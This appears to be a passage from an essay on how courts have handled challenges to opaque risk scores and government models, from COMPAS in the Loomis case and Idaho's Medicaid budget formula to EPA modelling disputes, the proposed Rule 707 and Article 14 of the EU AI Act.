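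A narrower moral objection can identify one of the model's assumptions. For example, the defense lawyer can say it is unfair to count arrests that never led to a conviction, and propose counting convictions instead. She can also cite the presumption of innocence, though the prosecutor will answer that bail is about future risk rather than guilt.

### What Eric Loomis could check

Eric Loomis had much less information than the lawyer in the example, who had the county's records. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high on all three of its scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge mentioned the assessment when he ruled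 out probation. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, called its method a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighted each factor. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could at least check what went into the score. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts showed the score was inaccurate.

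This gives a defendant some protection against clerical errors. But if the true number of arrests had been ten, Loomis could not have shown whether the correction would lower his score. He also could not have questioned the weight COMPAS gave to arrests. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not even know whether the tool was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

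Full access might not have changed the result. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, so an error in it would have made no difference. Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test, but the justices did not consider this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. They summarised studies for and against the tool, then said they could not judge how reliable the research was. They also rejected his objection to the tool's use of gender.

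The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. A score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it must not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely in the community under supervision. Reports that contain a score must also warn the judge of four things:

- The owner has kept the weights secret.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on a Wisconsin population.
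- Some studies raise the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Its users must keep checking and adjusting it as populations change.

These warnings identify real assumptions, but they don't help a judge decide what to do about them. If nobody has tested the tool in Wisconsin, a high score there could mean more or less risk than the national figures suggest. A judge might reduce every score by some arbitrary amount, or she might read the same paragraph in so many files that she stops noticing it. It would help her more to know how many people with this score had been rearrested in her county, and how many had been convicted.

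In her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson concluded that a judge who considers COMPAS must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. This added requirement may be more useful to lawyers, because they can argue on appeal that a score affected the sentence only if they know what the judge concluded from it. However, a judge can meet the requirement by writing that the score confirmed an existing view, which is roughly what the judge in Loomis's case said.

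### Seeing a model and running it

Lawyers who challenge federal regulations have better access to a model's assumptions, because an agency that relies on a model for a rule must let the public comment on them. McGarity and Wagner illustrate this with *McLouth Steel v. Thomas*, in which a steel company asked EPA to take its waste off the hazardous list. EPA refused after using a model of how pollutants spread from waste into groundwater. It had never properly invited comments on the model, and it answered the company's criticisms as if the matter were closed. The court ruled for the company. EPA did better in a later case about air pollution, where it had explained its assumptions, asked for comments and changed some of the model's settings in response.

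A copy of the model may not be enough if the lawyer can't run it. Wagner and colleagues mention a series of English cases about access to the models used to evaluate drugs for the National Health Service. In one 2008 case, the drug company Eisai had received a read-only copy of a spreadsheet that estimated whether its Alzheimer's drug was worth the cost. The company could see the formulas but could not change an assumption and see how the result changed. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a version that Eisai could run.

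A court may refuse to review an influential model even when the model is public and anyone can criticize it. According to McGarity and Wagner, the tobacco industry challenged EPA's public assessment of the risks of second-hand smoke, but a federal appeals court refused to review it because the assessment did not itself oblige anyone to do anything. Other governments might ban smoking in public places because of the assessment, but the court considered those bans to be their own decisions.

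### The Idaho budget formula

A lawsuit in Idaho got much further than Loomis did. The state's Medicaid programme, public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in institutions. Each year an assessor visits them and fills in a form of about six pages, with questions such as whether they need help eating. Software then calculates a budget by starting from a fixed sum and adding or subtracting an amount for each answer. One woman's calculation began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a total.

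In 2011 Idaho sent people notices of budget cuts without explaining the reasons. It said the reasons were "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil-liberties group that represented the people affected. A federal judge blocked the cuts and ordered the state to hand over specified documents behind the calculations. This access was essential because the worst problems were in the data rather than the formula.

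In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho described how the state had built the tool. Officials started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. They threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. In 643 of the others, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems. More had missing or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The officials finally loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733 of them, about a fifth of the original number. Nobody found out why at the time. (The court says that 66% of the sample went unused, which seems to leave out the 1,300 records discarded at the start.)

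The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically significant result. The judge thought so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found. More basically, a large sample doesn't help if the missing records differ from the rest. The state's own analyst had found substantially too few records from the region around Caldwell, where a change in record-keeping had left the data incomplete. If care costs more there, a formula based mostly on other regions will set budgets there too low.

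The plaintiffs could also show that the tool was setting budgets too low. One state official estimated that about 15% of participants might need a larger budget than the tool gave them, and another put the figure at up to 10%. When the state still allowed staff to review the tool's figures, they increased 62% of the budgets they reviewed. The opinion does not report how many people asked for a review, and if most of them already had low budgets, the share among all participants would be smaller. The state had since abolished these reviews. It also knew it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so.

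The lawsuit itself was one reason the formula went untested. A programme manager testified that the department had always meant to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice once the case began. The advice is understandable, since a test might have produced evidence for the other side, but it left people with an untested formula for longer.

The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, violating their constitutional right to due process. To decide a due process claim, a court weighs the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the cost to the government. The plaintiffs could therefore win by proving a high risk of mistakes, without showing what each budget should have been. The judge did not treat the formula as a technical choice for the agency to make.

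He was also less willing than the Wisconsin court to accept secrecy. Assessors used a copyrighted booklet to score each person's abilities and behaviour, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing. The publisher feared that it would lose money and that people would learn which answers to give. The judge thought the state could protect the publisher by releasing only the relevant pages, under a court order restricting their use. A similar order could have let Loomis's expert examine the weights in COMPAS without publishing them.

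### Who pays, and what a win brings

The Idaho judge awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 for four years' work, not counting their work on the motions he was deciding. The state had to pay because federal law lets courts make a government that loses a civil rights case pay its opponents' lawyers. The total would have been an absurd sum for one participant to spend on correcting her own budget, but spread over the programme's 3,600 or so participants it is about $110 each.

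Even an individual appeal was difficult. A service coordinator, who helps participants arrange their care, testified that a hearing usually took two to four hours, after many more hours of gathering documents and preparing witnesses. Nobody was paid specifically for this work. Almost 39% of the participants had no legal guardian, and the coordinator said none of her clients could manage an appeal without help.

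A lawyer at a bail hearing has neither the time nor the money for such an investigation. But the county uses the same tool to score thousands of defendants, so public defenders could share the cost of one thorough challenge and reuse the results until the county changes the tool.

After the plaintiffs won, the two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair Idaho's formula, so the judge told the parties to work out a plan together. Later in 2016 they asked the court to approve a settlement, described in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* (2016). Under it, an outside consultant would help design a new tool, perhaps within two years, and everyone would keep their existing budgets in the meantime. According to the ACLU of Idaho's page on the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to introduce a fair system, and the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up. The ACLU is not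 neutral, but the appointment supports its complaint about delay. A court can apparently find a model too unreliable to use long before anyone agrees on a replacement.

### Arkansas and Houston

Two other well-known victories depended even less on proving an assumption wrong. Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled Medicaid recipients should get, until the state introduced an algorithm that sharply reduced the hours for some of them. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new system because the agency had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. The litigation also revealed a coding error that affected people with cerebral palsy, but the court did not base its ruling on it. An agency that loses on such grounds can try to adopt the same formula again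 after giving proper notice.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged scores that estimated how much each of them had improved pupils' test results. The district could dismiss a teacher for low scores, but the private company that calculated the scores kept its program secret. A federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He rejected their argument that the scores were too irrational for a school district to use. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

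The Houston teachers got further than Loomis with the same complaint about secrecy. One reason may be that Loomis could check his answers to the questions and the judge cited other grounds for his sentence, while a teacher could lose her job largely because of a score she could not reproduce. The Houston case did not show whether any of the scores were wrong. Idaho's was the only one of these cases decided on defects in how officials had built the model.

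### One assumption or forty

Courts that defer to an agency's expertise demand more from challengers than the Idaho court did. Wagner and colleagues describe an industry group that met that demand. In 1998 EPA set a standard of zero for chloroform in drinking water, following its usual assumption that no dose of a cancer-causing chemical is safe. The Chlorine Chemistry Council pointed to evidence that chloroform causes cancer only above a certain dose, which would mean that some level above zero is safe and the standard was wrong. The law required EPA to use the best available science, and in 2000 the D.C. Circuit overturned the standard because EPA had disregarded this evidence.

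The industry group named one assumption whose effect was obvious, and it had evidence for an alternative. Supporting an alternative is often the hardest part. A National Research Council panel later recommended that EPA give up a standard assumption only if the evidence for another is "clearly superior", a test the panel compared to proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Wagner and colleagues complain that the panel did not explain how to tell when evidence meets this test. The test is also very hard to meet for anyone who objects to an assumption that EPA adopted only because it lacked data.

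Opponents of a regulation can avoid the problem by listing every uncertainty in the model until it looks worthless. They don't have to say what the right answer is or whether any of the flaws affects the result. Wagner and colleagues say the tobacco industry explicitly adopted this strategy. They also quote the law professor Daniel Farber, who observed that scientists' own words, such as "uncertainty", are "music to the ears of cross-examiners".

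In 2003 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group partly funded by companies that stood to lose from limits on carbon emissions, asked the US government to stop distributing a national assessment of climate change. It argued that the climate models had "struck out" because they could not reproduce the current climate and had made wrong predictions about warming in the atmosphere and at the poles. Comparing a model with observations is a fair test, and the group was specific about where it thought the models had failed. But Wagner and colleagues point out that such critics do not have to offer a better explanation of the evidence.

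A long list of faults can be less damaging than it sounds. Suppose a model has 40 unrelated weaknesses, each of which could move the result by about 1% in either direction. Most would cancel out, and their combined effect would typically be about 6% (√40 = 6.3). It would reach 40% only if all of them moved the result the same way. A single wrong assumption, such as counting every arrest as a crime, can easily matter more. A judge given such a list should ask the challenger which fault changes the result most, and by how much.

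Courts have sometimes refused to treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. Under President George W. Bush, EPA's administrator said that scientific uncertainty prevented the agency from regulating carbon dioxide or tightening its limits on particle pollution. Judges overturned both decisions. In the carbon dioxide case, the Supreme Court said in 2007 that if EPA had enough information to decide whether the gas endangered people, it had to decide, even if some uncertainty remained.

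Agencies can exploit uncertainty too. In California's San Joaquin Valley, officials used an air-quality model to plan how to meet the federal limit on ozone. James Fine and Dave Owen, whose study Wagner and colleagues cite, found that the plan discussed uncertainty in general terms but did not show how the modellers had dealt with it or what it might mean for people's health. Few outsiders with the necessary expertise took part in the process. Fine and Owen suspect that a wider group would have caught errors in the model, which is plausible but hard to prove.

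### Putting several models side by side

Wagner and colleagues want modellers to present several models, or several versions of one model with different assumptions. The table of reoffenders above is a simple example. A judge can see from it that the label depends on the choice between arrests and convictions, which a margin of error around 36% would not show. Climate scientists already have different groups run the same standard experiments and compare the results.

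Nobody seems to have tested whether judges would use such comparisons well. In laboratory studies, people who combine other people's estimates often average them. A judge who averaged 36% and 21% would get 28.5%, which is neither the risk of rearrest nor the risk of conviction. Because 28.5% is just below the cut-off in the example, she would release the defendant. The parties could also choose only the versions that suited them. The comparison is therefore most useful if somebody explains what each version predicts.

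Wagner and colleagues propose that courts enforce good modelling practice. A court would check whether the agency had explained its assumptions, tried alternatives and invited criticism from people with different interests. If it had, the court would leave the model's results alone. Judges would need less technical skill, and agencies would have a reason to be open. But Judge Battey applied a simpler version in the Black Hills logging case and upheld a model that could not measure the harm in dispute. The longer list of requirements might have exposed that gap if the court had also asked whether the agency's disclosures answered the challenger's complaint.

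Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that greater openness also has a drawback, since a full account of a model's uncertainties could make it harder for outsiders to follow. They suggest paying for groups that could not otherwise afford to take part. The Idaho case gives this idea some support, because the state's documents became useful once the participants had lawyers and an expert who could spend years studying them.

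### Neutral experts and Rule 707

Federal judges can already appoint a neutral expert. In the rearrest example, the expert could check how many arrests led to a conviction, run the tool again and report the effect on the label. This would spare the defence much of the cost. The expert could not settle whether the court should count arrests or convictions, since that depends on what the law is meant to prevent. Outside help can also fall short, as in Idaho, where the parties' plan to bring in a consultant did not produce a new system on time.

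The proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would put more of the burden on the party relying on machine output by requiring it to show that the output is reliable. The draft that the judiciary published for comment in 2025 covered output offered without an expert witness. The rule is not in force, and on the usual timetable a rule approved in 2026 could not take effect before December 2027.

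Rule 707 would help a lawyer in a civil trial, because she could demand to know what data the system used without first finding a fault in it. English courts instead presume that a computer was working properly. But the rule would rarely apply at sentencing or bail hearings, where courts use the risk scores that critics worry about most, so it would not have helped Loomis even in a federal court. It also would not cover judges' review of the models behind regulations.

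### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has tried to influence the person who reads the output. Article 14 of its AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Companies that supply these systems must enable the overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the administration of justice, as Gültekin-Várkonyi notes, so these rules cover systems that help judges establish facts or apply the law.

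Laux and Ruschemeier think the law gives this duty to the wrong party. Automation bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, and its causes include working conditions and motivation as well as software design. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give a judge more than four minutes for each bail hearing. The court must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but Article 14 does not make it responsible for making them aware of the bias.

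A breach would also be difficult to prove. A supplier could argue that its warning had enabled the judge to stay aware, and a single decision would seldom show that she had relied too much on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now in preparation should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. That might lead suppliers to test whether users notice errors, which would be better evidence than a warning in a manual.

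These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Once they apply, Article 14 may prompt a judge to question a score, but it does not itself give the defendant's lawyer the data or formula she would need to answer the judge's questions.
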